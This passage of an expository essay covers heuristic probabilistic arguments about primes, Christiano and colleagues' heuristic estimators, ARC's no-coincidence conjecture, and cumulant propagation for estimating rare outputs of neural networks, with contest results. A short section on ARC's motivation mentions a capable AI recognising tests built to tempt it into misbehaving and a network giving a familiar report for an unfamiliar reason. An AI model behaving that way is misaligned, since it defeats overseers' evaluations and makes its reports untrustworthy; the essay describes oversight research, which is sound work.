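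A legitimate correction should also use the same random set for every question. Táfula (2025), in *A note on the Cramér-Granville model*, fixes z in Granville's model as log x/log log log x and proves that a single set of whole numbers satisfies the Bateman–Horn estimate for every admissible family of polynomials, along with Hardy and Littlewood's formula for Goldbach's conjecture. These predictions therefore can't contradict one another. The "A or B" trick lacks this consistency because it needs a different property for each conclusion, and the conclusions conflict.

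The best evidence for a correction is a new prediction that could have turned out wrong. The random sieve has led to one about long gaps. Under Cramér's rule, a share of about e^(−λ) of prime gaps are longer than λ times the average, and an old conjecture extends this rule to λ almost as large as log x. Assuming a strong form of the tuple conjecture, Jha (2026), in *The Poisson Tail Conjecture for primes in short intervals*, uses methods from Banks and colleagues' analysis to show that the rule holds for λ up to e^(0.38s) and fails once λ is somewhat larger than e^(1.41s), where s = √(log log x·log log log x). Beyond that point, long gaps are more common than the rule predicts, by a factor that grows without limit. The result also conflicts with part of a recent conjecture by Kuperberg about the number of primes in short intervals.

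### How much still depends on judgement

Christiano and colleagues are not satisfied even with corrected random models, because each covers a narrow range of questions and mathematicians decide informally whether it applies. Their example is the common view that Cramér's model suits only "global" questions. That rule has a poor record. Questions about short intervals seemed global enough for the model until 1985. The total error in the count of primes is clearly a global question, but Pintz showed that both Cramér's model and Granville's get its size wrong.

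The corrected models also leave room for discretion. Granville and Lumley expect their method to be more accurate when z is larger, but they can't count the survivors reliably once z is well above log x, so they usually stop sieving below log x. For intervals of length about log x, that cutoff can lead them to predict more primes than any admissible pattern allows, so they sieve up to y instead. They hope the choice of cutoff makes little difference for longer intervals, but they don't know whether it does.

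Whether a conjecture holds can depend on the choice of random model. Paul Erdős, Andrew Odlyzko and András Sárközy conjectured that for every large q, products of two primes no larger than q leave, on division by q, every remainder that shares no factor with q. Nobody has proved this, even assuming the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Banks (2026), in *Products of two elements of Granville's random model in residue classes*, proves that it is almost surely true in Granville's model, and that the same proof works for Cramér's. In the random sieve it fails with probability at least one half, because the sieve may delete all the odd numbers, and products of the remaining even numbers never leave an odd remainder when q is even.

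This failure is easy to repair. Banks and colleagues had already noted that the sieve can delete remainder 0 for all the smallest primes, as the real sieve does, without affecting their main theorems. But whoever makes the repair has to know that primes above 2 are odd and that this matters for the question. Cramér's model gives the expected answer here even though it ignores divisibility, so a model can give the right answer without containing the relevant structure. Researchers still use models of Cramér's type for new problems. *Gilbreath's conjecture* (2026) applies one to the claim that if we write out the primes and repeatedly take the differences between neighbours, ignoring signs, every new row begins with 1.

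Some of this disagreement may be less serious than it looks. Granville's model and the random sieve work differently, yet their predictions agree on the main terms for prime patterns, on Maier's irregularities and on the largest gap between primes. Once someone decides that remainders are the facts that matter, they have little freedom to steer these predictions. But no rule justifies that decision, and the polynomial g⁸ + u³ is never prime even though it passes every test based on remainders.

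## What would a formal theory of such arguments have to achieve?

Mathematicians decide case by case which facts a random model of the primes has to include. Christiano and colleagues asked in 2022 whether a fixed rule could decide instead, much as a proof checker checks a proof without relying on anyone's judgement. Their paper describes what such a rule would have to do, shows where their best attempt fails, and leaves finding one as an open problem.

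### An estimator in place of a proof checker

A proof checker is a program that takes a statement and a claimed proof and returns "true", "false" or "undecided". Until somebody finds a proof, it returns "undecided" for the twin prime conjecture, however strong the heuristic case is. A *heuristic estimator* takes a statement and any number of arguments, and always returns a probability. It can also take a quantity, such as the number of twin primes up to a million, and return a best guess. With no arguments it returns a default guess, and each new argument may raise or lower it. The estimator also has to be fast, since otherwise it could count the twin primes directly without using the arguments.

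A simple estimator can give inconsistent estimates. Suppose a program accepts only proofs that a quantity lies between two bounds, and returns the midpoint of the tightest bounds it has. Now take two statements about which nobody can prove anything. Either both are true, only the first is, only the second is, or neither is. Each of these four possibilities has the value 1 if true and 0 if false, so the program estimates each at 1/2. The estimates add up to 2, although exactly one possibility must be true. A sensible program would return 1/4 for each.

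### Six properties

Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have.

| Property | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Constants | The estimate of a known number is that number | No argument about primes moves the estimate of 168 away from 168 |
| Linearity | Estimates add up as the quantities do | The estimates for primes up to 1,000 and from 1,001 to 2,000 add up to the estimate for primes up to 2,000 |
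| Respect for proofs | Once the estimator has a proven bound in suitable form, no other argument can push the estimate past it | Given the proof that one of n and n + 1 is even, the estimated number of neighbouring prime pairs never exceeds 1 |
| Irrelevant arguments | They change nothing | Calculating digits of √2 does not affect the estimate for twin primes |
| Repetition and order | They make no difference | Pointing out twice that x and x + 2 have the same parity doubles the estimate for twin primes only once |
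| Presumption of independence | With no reason to connect two quantities, the estimate of their product is the product of their estimates | Given only the density of the primes, x and x + 2 are both prime with probability 1/(log N)² |

An estimator that is linear and respects proofs must give two provably equal quantities the same estimate once it has the proof. For example, m − 1 and m + 1 are twin primes exactly when m² − 1 is a product of two primes, so the estimated number of m satisfying each condition must be the same.

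The properties about irrelevant arguments and independence are still informal, because nobody has defined when an argument is irrelevant or what counts as a reason to connect two quantities. Tao's rule refers to an "obvious" correlation, which leaves the same judgement to the reader. Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties, and they don't claim that having all six would make an estimator reasonable.

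### The acceptance test

They therefore add a test that uses arguments mathematicians already trust. Each test case consists of a quantity, an informal argument about it and the value the argument leads to. In one case, the quantity is the number of twin primes below 2²⁵⁶ and the value is Hardy and Littlewood's estimate. To pass, the estimator must accept some formal version of the argument and keep its estimate close to that value whatever other arguments anyone adds, even ones chosen to mislead.

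How much later arguments may change an estimate depends on the case. For twin primes, they may change it only by a proportion that shrinks to zero as the range grows, because any larger change would contradict the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture. For the chance that SHA-256 turns a random input into all zeros, it is easy to find arguments that shift the estimate by about 2⁻²⁵⁶, but a shift of 2⁻¹²⁸ would be a major discovery in cryptanalysis.

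An estimator could pass any fixed list of cases if its designer wrote the answers into the program. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to judge estimators on cases the designers have not seen, and they planned to keep a large private collection of them.

The history of primes in short intervals shows a weakness in the test, which treats an argument as probably spurious if its conclusion would astonish specialists. In 1984, a natural test case would have been the number of starting points up to x where an interval of length (log x)³ contains noticeably too many or too few primes. Cramér's model predicts that this number eventually stops growing, but it actually grows faster than x^0.99. To pass the test on this case, an estimator would have had to reject the argument from Buchstab's function. The twin prime formula is a safer test case because it agrees with counts up to 10¹⁸. But for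 a less thoroughly checked formula, passing the test may show only that an estimator agrees with current opinion.

### A small circuit

Christiano and colleagues suggest starting with simpler questions than those about primes. A *boolean circuit* takes inputs of 0 or 1 and passes them through a sequence of gates, each of which combines two earlier values into a new 0 or 1. The task is to estimate how often the final gate outputs 1 when the inputs are set by fair coin flips.

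The simplest method treats the two values entering every gate as independent. In their three-input example, this gives 30/64, but the right answer is 2/8. Here is a circuit that reproduces those figures, with inputs z₁, z₂ and z₃.

| Gate | Equals 1 when | Estimate | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | exactly one of z₁ and z₃ is 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B | z₁ or z₂ is 1 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| C | z₂ or z₃ is 1 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
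| D | A and B are both 1 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| E | A and C are both 1 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Output | exactly one of D and E is 1 | 30/64 | 2/8 |

Every estimate is correct except the one for the last gate. If D and E were independent, exactly one of them would be 1 with probability 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64. But both depend on A, so they tend to be 1 together.

A in this circuit is like parity in the twin prime estimate, and Tao's advanced heuristic suggests conditioning on it. When A is 0, so is the output. When A is 1, B and C are each 1 with probability 3/4, and treating them as independent gives 3/8 for the output. The overall estimate is then 3/16, or 19 percent, much closer to the true 25 percent than the original estimate of 47 percent. The remaining error arises because B and C can't both be 0 when A is 1, since that would require all three inputs to be 0, which would make A 0.

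With three inputs, anyone can try all eight cases. For a large circuit, the usual method is to run it on random inputs and count how often it outputs 1. This is infeasible for rare events, since it takes about 2²⁵⁶ runs to tell a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹². Sampling also doesn't show why a circuit behaves as it does, and it works equally well on a circuit that someone has deliberately scrambled so that nobody can follow it. Christiano and colleagues want an estimate that comes from the circuit's structure, as the twin prime estimate comes from the structure of the primes rather than from a table of pairs.

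### Keeping track of correlations

The best attempt at a general method in "Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" works on circuits that add and multiply real numbers, with inputs drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The simplest version tracks only averages, and it estimates the average of a product by multiplying the averages of the two factors. For an input z, it therefore estimates the average of z × z as 0, although the true average is 1.

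*Covariance propagation* also keeps track of how pairs of values vary together. The covariance of X and Y is the average of XY minus the product of their averages, so presuming independence means setting it to zero. If the method has the right covariance for X and Y, it gets the average of XY exactly right. But the covariance of XY with a third value Z depends on how all three vary together, which their pairwise covariances don't determine. The method therefore assumes that the three follow a joint bell curve.

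*Cumulants* extend the idea to larger groups. The cumulant of a single value is its average, and the cumulant of a pair is its covariance. For three values it is what remains of the average of XYZ after subtracting everything that the averages and covariances account for:

E[XYZ] − E[X]E[Y]E[Z] − Cov(X,Y)E[Z] − Cov(X,Z)E[Y] − Cov(Y,Z)E[X]

Here E is the average. Cumulants of four or more values similarly isolate the relations among the whole group. *Cumulant propagation* takes a list of groups, estimates the cumulant of each from the cumulants of earlier values, and sets the cumulant of every other group to zero.

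In this system, an argument is a list of groups of related values. To argue that an estimate is wrong, one names a group whose relation it left out. The estimator combines two people's arguments by merging their lists, so repetition and order make no difference. Hardy and Littlewood's correction has much the same form. It consists of one relation between n and n + 2 for each small prime, on the presumption that there are no others.

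According to Christiano and colleagues, cumulant propagation has all the properties they want except respect for proofs. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1. The covariance of X and Y is 0.9, as is that of Y and Z, but nobody has listed the pair X and Z, so the method sets its covariance to zero. The estimated average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is then

1 + 4 + 1 − 4 × 0.9 − 4 × 0.9 + 2 × 0 = −1.2

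A square is never negative, so its average can't be −1.2. The mistake was to set the covariance between X and Z to zero. If X and Z each follow Y closely, they can't be unrelated to each other, and the two known covariances force the third to be at least 0.62. Presuming independence contradicts those known covariances, though it is natural for two quantities about which nobody knows anything.

We can repair the negative estimate by choosing the missing covariance so that the joint distribution is as spread out as the known facts allow. The missing covariance is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the average of the square is 0.42. Raising the estimate to zero would be worse, because it discards the information in the covariances and can break linearity.

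This works for covariances with a moderate amount of computing time, but not for higher cumulants. In another of their examples, X has mean 0, variance 1, a fourth cumulant of 100, and third and fifth cumulants of 0. Setting the sixth cumulant to 0 as well gives an estimate of −9,085 for the average of (100X − X³)², although the average of a square can't be negative. (They print −8,485 because they take the average of X⁴ to be 100, when it is 103.) In this case there is no most spread-out distribution, and they know of no efficient general repair.

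### How valid arguments mislead

Even an ideal estimator would sometimes move away from the truth after taking a valid argument into account. Christiano and colleagues show this with a sum of three unknown signs, but primes also provide an example. There are 25 more primes up to 100,000 that leave remainder 3 on division by 4 than leave remainder 1. An estimator that treats each prime's remainder as a coin flip starts by estimating this difference as 0. If somebody then proves that 5 is a prime with remainder 1, the estimate should drop to −1, which is further from 25 even though the argument is valid and the estimator has treated it correctly.

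Someone who wants to mislead can distort the estimate much more. There are 4,783 primes with remainder 1 in this range, and a person who presents all of them and none of the others moves the estimate to −4,783 without saying anything false. The estimator goes wrong just by adding up the terms it has been shown, which is a different mistake from generalising from a selected list of examples.

A proof that the lead is small would limit how far the estimate could be pushed, since the estimator has to stay within proven bounds. But Christiano and colleagues found quantities for which even a proven bound doesn't help. They construct one from an infinite sum of random-looking terms so that it always lies between −1 and 1. However many terms the estimator has already been given, someone can always choose further ones that push the estimate close to either end.

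Letting two opponents take turns doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a third of the terms in a sum are +2 and the rest are −1, so they average zero, and each is multiplied by a weight that shrinks along the sequence. The weights shrink slowly enough that the +2 terms alone would add up to infinity, but fast enough that the whole sum is finite. If each side reveals one term per turn, the side arguing for a large total adds more than the other subtracts, and the estimate grows without limit.

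Arguments made in good faith can also combine badly. Suppose n towns are joined by one-way roads, each with a positive weight, and the weight of a round trip is the product of the weights of its roads. We want to estimate the total weight of all round trips that visit each town once. A basic estimate uses the average weight of all the roads. One person improves it by using the average weight of the roads leaving each town, and another by using the average for the roads entering each town. If these two improvements are independent, the combined estimate is the product of the two improved estimates divided by the basic one. For many kinds of random map, this combined estimate is better than either improved estimate alone.

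An estimate based on picking n roads at random, with heavy roads more likely, is far worse than the basic estimate when a few roads have enormous weights. Picking the same road twice spoils both the pattern of departures and the pattern of arrivals, so the two are correlated. Correcting for repeated roads makes the estimate good again, which suggests that the bad result was a sign of an overlooked argument.

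Allowing for deliberate selection requires knowing who chose the arguments and why, but a heuristic estimator receives only the arguments. (Choosing a true fact for its effect on a random model is a trick similar to selecting arguments.) Christiano and colleagues still consider the estimates reasonable when nobody has selected the arguments for their effect. They also think badly behaved quantities, such as these sums, are the only ones for which selection prevents an estimate from settling. If selection did this for ordinary quantities too, no estimator could pass the acceptance test.

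### Does every regularity have a reason?

If twin primes stopped appearing beyond some large number, anyone who kept searching would eventually stop expecting more, despite the heuristic argument for them. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that there would have to be a reason for their absence, some relation between x and x + 2 that everybody had missed. More generally, they suspect that every true mathematical statement has a heuristic argument that makes it at least plausible.

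A statement is implausible, in the sense used here, if arguments can push its estimated probability arbitrarily close to zero and no further argument can bring it back up. The conjecture is that for some good estimator, no true statement is implausible. A bad estimator can easily achieve this too, for instance by always following the longest argument, so the conjecture is interesting only for estimators that reason from structure, as the twin prime argument does, rather than simply counting successful cases.

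Some true statements must look very unlikely. If a number's binary digits are as unpredictable as coin flips, a correct list of its first hundred digits has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and there is no reason why it is that list and not another. But writing the list down takes about a hundred binary digits. Christiano and colleagues therefore expect the probability of a true statement k binary digits long to end up not much below 2⁻ᵏ. This conjecture rules out simple regularities that hold by coincidence, but allows complicated ones.

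Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center gives a milder example. Suppose it takes ten binary digits to specify each possibility, and each has a 1 percent chance of happening. There are about a thousand such possibilities, so about ten will happen, and not all of them need a reason.

The main evidence is historical. When Chebyshev noticed in 1853 that primes with remainder 3 seemed to be ahead, he had no explanation. Christiano and colleagues ask how confident he should have been that somebody would find one. The eventual explanation relies on the squares of primes and a generalized Riemann hypothesis, so it was available as a heuristic argument long before anyone could claim a proof. (A footnote in their paper has the primes biased towards remainder 1, apparently by mistake. The main text gives remainder 3.)

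They believe that mathematicians have found adequate heuristic explanations for a significant majority of well-studied regularities, although many of these still lack proofs. They expect that a determined search would explain a remaining regularity within months or perhaps years. The bias in last digits fits this expectation well, since Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan explained most of it in the paper that drew attention to it. The largest number of primes in an interval of length between log x and (log x)² fits less well. In 2020, Granville and Lumley could not explain why their formula for this number bends the opposite way from the data.

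The prediction is hard to refute, because anyone can say that the explanation hasn't turned up yet. It also depends on an informal idea of what an explanation is. Christiano and colleagues' best candidate for a counterexample is the claim that the standard axioms of set theory never lead to a contradiction. There are infinitely many possible proofs, and if each had an independent chance of ending in a contradiction, one almost surely would. The axioms have a special structure that may explain why none does, but nobody can say whether a good estimator would accept that explanation.

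### Coincidences in circuits

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a similar *no-coincidence principle*, that outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have reasons. For example, mathematicians believe that every digit appears equally often in π, although nobody has proved it. If 11 percent of the digits were 3s, Gowers's principle implies that there would be a reason.

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, published in February 2025, turns the idea into a precise conjecture about *reversible* circuits, which never send two different inputs to the same output. Each circuit takes and returns 3n binary digits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros.

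There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If the outputs look random, each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of also ending in n zeros, so we should expect about 2ⁿ such cases. The chance that there are none is about e^(−2ⁿ), which for n = 10 is roughly 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. But some circuits have no such cases for a simple reason, such as a circuit that flips every digit and so turns n final zeros into n final ones.

The conjecture is that some fast checking program, given a circuit and an accompanying string of advice, meets two conditions:

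- For every circuit with the property, some reasonably short string makes the program accept.
- For 99 percent of random circuits, no string does.

The string serves as a heuristic argument. The program may accept a circuit that lacks the property if the circuit has suspicious structure. For example, suppose a circuit leaves its first n digits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n without regard to them. For an input that ends in n zeros, only the n middle digits then affect whether the output also ends in n zeros. Each of their 2ⁿ settings has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing such an output, so the chance that none does is about 37 percent. The program has to accept the circuits of this kind that have the property, and it may accept the others too.

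This tolerance makes the conjecture much weaker than NP = coNP, which says roughly that whenever a search problem has no solution, there is a short proof of that fact. The two would be equivalent if the second condition covered every circuit without the property. Most complexity theorists think NP = coNP is false, and so do the researchers who proposed the weaker conjecture.

The exact wording took several attempts. An early version used circuits that always output 1, but a program could recognise most of them by trying a few inputs, without any advice. *A computational no-coincidence principle*, in a version with readers' comments, also describes an attempt with networks of points and lines, where the coincidence was having far more triangles than expected. The network version was true, but for a reason too simple to be interesting.

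The conjecture is only that a suitable string exists, not that anybody can find it. A circuit's maker could presumably hide the reason for its behaviour well enough that nobody else would discover it. The center also suspects that the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor disprove the conjecture if it is true, because a proof would have to rule out circuits that have the property by chance. The best available evidence would then be a particular checking program that seems to work.

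### What has happened since

Two works from 2024 looked for better conditions on estimators. Eric Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* studies how far estimators for boolean circuits can satisfy both linearity and respect for proofs. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* adds a requirement that the original six properties do not obviously imply, which is that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. For example, if an estimator could already predict that further arguments would probably raise its estimate for twin primes by 30 percent, that estimate should already have been higher.

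The evidence on the circuit conjecture is thin. Neyman reports that in experiments with small reversible circuits that have the property, the reason was obvious from looking at the circuit. This is encouraging, but small circuits have little room for hidden structure. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) offers a proof that, under an additional assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. That makes it more useful if true and easier to refute if false. No counterexample seems to be known, but the conjecture's supporters say that many theoretical computer scientists expect it to fail. The supporters would abandon it themselves if more than a tiny share of random circuits turned out to have the property, because having the property would then no longer be an outrageous coincidence.

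The Alignment Research Center had already stopped working directly on the conjecture when the conjecture was published, although its research still partly depended on something like it being true. The center's *Competing with sampling* attributes most of the group's progress in 2025 to a more specific goal, predicting a neural network's outputs better than random sampling does. A later overview from the center, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, also makes this goal central to the programme and says that earlier accounts leave out much of what now matters to it.

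This is a change of direction more than an abandonment. The new goal has a clear standard of success because anyone can measure how accurate sampling is, whereas the acceptance test had no clear standard. But the new goal does not require an estimator that can judge arguments about primes, and the search for an estimator with all six properties does not appear to have succeeded.

### Can statistics and logic share one formalism?

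There may be no such estimator. The twin prime argument combines statistics and deduction, but so does most of applied mathematics, and that doesn't mean a single system of rules governs both. Mathematicians choose a random model because it suits the subject, then reason about it with ordinary logic. On this view, the success of heuristics in number theory shows that simple models often describe primes well, but it doesn't show that there is a general logic of heuristic arguments.

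Hardy and Littlewood noted that presuming independence for all the primes below n, instead of only those up to √n, halves the estimated density of primes near n. Yet having no prime factor below n is provably equivalent to having none up to √n. An estimator consistent with proofs must therefore give both conditions the same value, but the presumption of independence doesn't determine which value. The prime number theorem gives the correct density here, but a general theory would also have to handle cases where no such theorem exists.

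Christiano and colleagues have several reasons to think a common formalism is possible. In the arguments they examined, presuming independence is the only step that isn't ordinary deduction, so only one new kind of step needs formalising. They also compare circuits with propositional logic, the simple logic of "and", "or" and "not" that came before more powerful systems. If a program could carry uncertainty through a circuit coherently, it might be able to do the same through the steps of a longer argument. The estimator would only have to respond correctly when shown the cubic identity behind Fermat's equation or the formula with the zeta zeros, without having to discover either itself.

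The no-coincidence conjecture adds another reason, because a full explanation of one circuit may need both kinds of reasoning. Imagine a circuit that runs two tests on very large numbers and outputs 1 if either succeeds. The first test looks for two consecutive numbers that are both prime, and the second for a fourth power that is the sum of two others. The circuit never outputs 1. The first test always fails because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. A checker that accepted only counts would miss this deduction and predict that the test succeeds many times. For the second test, a count of how thinly fourth powers are spread is enough to show that success is very unlikely, without Wiles's proof or any other. A checker that accepted only deductions would miss this argument.

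If explanations of this sort always exist, a language for them has to include both deduction and estimation, but there may not be one general rule that combines the two. Cumulant propagation handles estimation fairly well by itself, but it fails where its default guesses conflict with a provable fact, such as that squares are never negative.

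## Does the record in number theory carry over to neural networks?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to use arguments like the twin prime estimate on neural networks. A network is a calculation made of simple *units* arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by *weights*, adds up the results and applies a simple function, often *ReLU*, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are useful. After that, the network is as fixed as the sequence of primes, and anyone who has the weights can work out its output for any input. It is much harder to work out how often the network will do something harmful across all the inputs it might receive.

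Nobody can prove much about how often a large network produces a rare output. Running the network on random inputs is also a poor way to estimate this, as it is with large circuits. ARC adds that a highly intelligent system may not fall for situations designed to tempt it into misbehaving.

ARC would rather estimate the frequency from the network's weights, using an argument that shows why the output occurs. Its example is a detector that raises an alarm only if three conditions all hold. Suppose each condition holds for one input in a million, and the structure of the network shows that the three are independent. The alarm then has probability 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three conditions separately takes about three million samples, whereas finding a single alarm takes about 10¹⁸. Multiplying the probabilities, as in the twin prime estimate, avoids most of that sampling, but the answer can be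 badly wrong if the conditions are related.

Such an argument might also show that a network has produced a familiar output for an unfamiliar reason. For example, a network might watch a safe through a camera and report that it is locked. On ordinary inputs, the argument explains the report by the visible position of the bolt. If the network later makes the same report but that argument no longer explains it, somebody should check the safe. ARC hopes to detect such cases, but the experiments below test only estimates of averages and probabilities.

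### A network with three units

A tiny network can show how the method works. Its input x comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. One unit computes ReLU(x) and another ReLU(−x). A third unit adds the two results and applies ReLU again. The output is therefore the absolute value of x, and its exact average is √(2/π), or about 0.798.

Now suppose we track only means and variances. Each of the first two units has mean 0.399 and variance 0.341, so their sum has mean 0.798. If they were independent, the variance of the sum would be 0.682. For a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, the average after ReLU is

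m·Φ(m/s) + s·φ(m/s)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the share of it below that point. This gives 0.871, which is 9 percent too high.

The two units are not independent, because whenever one is positive the other is zero. The average of their product is 0, so their covariance is −0.159. Including this covariance lowers the variance of the sum to 0.363 and the estimate to 0.824.

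| Method | Variance of the sum | Average output |
|---|---|---|
| Means and variances, units treated as independent | 0.682 | 0.871 |
| Covariance included | 0.363 | 0.824 |
| Exact | 0.363 | 0.798 |

The remaining 3 percent error comes from approximating the sum with a bell curve. The sum is never negative, but a bell curve with the same mean and variance puts 9 percent of its weight below zero, and replacing that part with zeros raises the average. Third- and higher-order cumulants describe such departures from a bell curve, so tracking them can reduce the error further.

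### Why random weights help and training may not

Wide networks with random weights suit this method well. Each unit adds up many small contributions, so the sum roughly follows a bell curve. Two units in the same layer receive the same inputs but apply different weights to them, so the contributions to their covariance mostly cancel. In a layer of n units, the typical correlation is about 1/√n, or 6 percent for 256 units.

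Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) prove in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that their method needs less computation than sampling to reach the same accuracy. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain network in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer.) They fix the number of layers, let the width n grow and average over random weights. To reach a small squared error ε², sampling takes about n²/ε² steps of arithmetic, while their method takes about n/ε². The proof covers networks with polynomial activation functions in place of ReLU, though they expect it to extend to ReLU.

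The presumption of independence therefore has a firmer basis here than it does for twin primes. The weights, unlike the primes, were drawn at random, so a theorem can average over the draws.

Even so, ARC's method needed a correction. Most covariances between different units shrink as the layer gets wider, but a unit's covariance with itself, its variance, does not. The same is true of higher cumulants in which one unit appears several times. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate these repeated terms more carefully, and in some versions also track a total over them. With these adjustments, the squared error fell like 1/n^K, where n is the width and K is the highest order of cumulant tracked, but when they removed both, the error stopped falling with width.

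Training can undo the cancellation because it chooses weights for their effect. One example is a set of n units that each compute a random weighted sum of the same n independent inputs, with no ReLU. If a later unit combines them with random weights, its variance is on average what it would be if the n units were independent. Choosing those weights to maximize the variance, without increasing their overall size, makes it about four times as large. This is a standard result about random matrices, and it holds even though the typical correlation between two units is only 1/√n.

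Covariance propagation would catch this example, because it tracks every pair. But training could also exploit relations among larger groups, which the method drops. ARC doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work even for a network with one hidden layer in which training adjusts only the final weights. For some choices of those weights, the largest cumulants are higher-order ones.

### Experiments on random and trained networks

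ARC's researchers started with trained language models. In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton estimated how often small models produce particular rare outputs. In his talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton reports that methods based on the models' internals beat plain sampling, but importance sampling worked best. It draws the inputs likely to produce the rare output more often, then corrects for the oversampling. The group then turned to simpler networks with random weights.

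In the 2026 paper, Wu and colleagues estimated the average output of random ReLU networks and compared the estimates with averages over about 17 billion (2³⁴) samples. At a width of 256, with equal amounts of arithmetic, the best versions of their method had a squared error about 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling for two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller for four. For eight hidden layers, sampling did better once the method tracked fourth-order cumulants. Sampling that spreads the inputs evenly improved on plain sampling by a factor of at most about 10.

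They also tested rare outputs by replacing the last ReLU with a check of whether the value exceeds 3. Their method used about as much arithmetic as running 5,695 samples. For an event much rarer than one in 5,695, that many samples usually include no instance of it, and guessing zero is more accurate than sampling. The method's relative error was below 30 percent for probabilities of about one in 570,000. It was more accurate than every alternative they tried for probabilities down to nearly one in 57 million.

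These comparisons count only arithmetic operations. Other operations take up most of the running time in the current code, though Wu and colleagues think more programming could fix this.

There is much less evidence for networks after training. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a network 8 units wide to imitate a random one 16 units wide. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the method's guarantees apply only before training starts. In 2025, ARC reported substantial progress on the one-hidden-layer case but no complete solution. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of small trained networks. One of them has only 432 weights, but ARC would still regard an estimate based on its structure that did as well as sampling as "a major research breakthrough".

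### An open contest

Outsiders have tested the method on random networks. In 2026 ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd invited anyone to estimate a network's average outputs from its weights, with a fixed limit on the amount of arithmetic. Entrants could use any method, including sampling.

Sampling did better on the Phase 1 networks, which had 32 layers of 256 units. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* says the best methods tended to be variations on sampling. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, by one entrant, reports a squared error of 8.4×10⁻⁵ for covariance propagation and 4.2×10⁻⁶ for an improved form of sampling. These figures are not adjusted for the amount of arithmetic each method used.

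*A technique census of Phase 1*, an entrant's survey prepared with the help of a language model, lists explanations for this. The small error from each layer neither grows nor fades, so the errors add up over 32 layers. One team found that the gain from tracking third-order cumulants fell from a factor of 46 at four layers to 1.3 at 32, where the calculation also became unstable.

The organisers then made the networks wider and shallower, with 16 layers of 1,024 units, to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. In *Everything we tried*, the one-person team 504aldo reported that its third-order method beat sampling by a factor of about 200 on the contest's score, which combines error with the amount of arithmetic used. The method was then in about tenth place. These are the entrant's own measurements, and the AI model Claude wrote the code.

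The results are consistent if we consider the ratio of the number of layers to the width. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times the Kth power of this ratio.

| Test | Width | Layers | Layers divided by width | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 paper | 256 | 2 | 1/128 | Cumulants better by about 1,000 |
| 2026 paper | 256 | 4 | 1/64 | Cumulants better by 10 to 100 |
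| 2026 paper | 256 | 8 | 1/32 | Sampling better than fourth-order cumulants |
| Contest, Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | Sampling better |
| Contest, Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | Cumulants better by about 200, by one entrant's figures |

Phase 2 has the same ratio as the four-layer networks in the paper, so it mostly confirms ARC's earlier finding that the method works at that ratio. Phase 1 shows where the method stops working. Neither phase involved trained networks.

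### Where the analogy holds

ARC's papers do not compare the records in number theory and machine learning point by point, so the comparison here is inference except where it cites a source.

In both subjects, people can easily make predictions and check them by counting. Networks allow more testing, because anyone can generate thousands of new random ones and measure how often an estimator fails, while there is only one sequence of primes. But counting can't check estimates for outputs too rare to sample, which are the ones ARC most wants to estimate, just as tables of primes didn't reveal Maier's irregularities.

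In both subjects, people have also improved predictions by identifying a dependence and correcting for it. In neural networks, the relation of a unit to itself plays much the same role as divisibility by a small prime does in number theory. Wu and colleagues found this dependence by analysing the error, and their correction applies to every network of the type they study.

Some corrections in the contest work for no known reason. According to the census, one Phase 1 entrant cut the error of covariance propagation by a factor of three by multiplying by 0.9921. This was as accurate as tracking third-order cumulants and took 1/500 of the arithmetic, but nobody has derived the number. In Phase 2, 504aldo halved the error by estimating part of the fourth-order cumulants from the covariances, with one fitted number for each layer. Nobody knows why this works either. Granville and Lumley's curve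 for the largest prime gap has the same weakness. ARC states in its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* that it is less interested in methods that depend heavily on finely tuned constants.

The census also describes errors that partly cancel between layers, so correcting them within the chain can make the final estimate worse. As with Christiano and colleagues' derivation of the prime number theorem, a good final answer does not show that the steps leading to it are accurate.

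### Where it breaks down

Number theorists can list the local dependences between n and n + 2 one prime at a time, and only the first few primes have much effect. There is no such list for a layer of 1,024 units, which contains about 178 million groups of three, and dependences within these groups matter even when the weights are random. Correcting the shape of each unit's distribution separately left a squared error of at least 4×10⁻⁶. Tracking relations among different units, with the fitted fourth-order correction, reduced it to 2×10⁻⁸.

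In a random network, one general formula covers all these groups. After training, some groups may matter far more than others, and researchers have to find out which. Wu and colleagues suggest splitting the weights into a structured part, which training has selected, and a random part. They cite an essay by Tao that applies the same division to the primes. Granville's model makes a similar split, but its structured part can be described in one sentence, whereas ARC expects the explanation of a network to be as long as the network itself.

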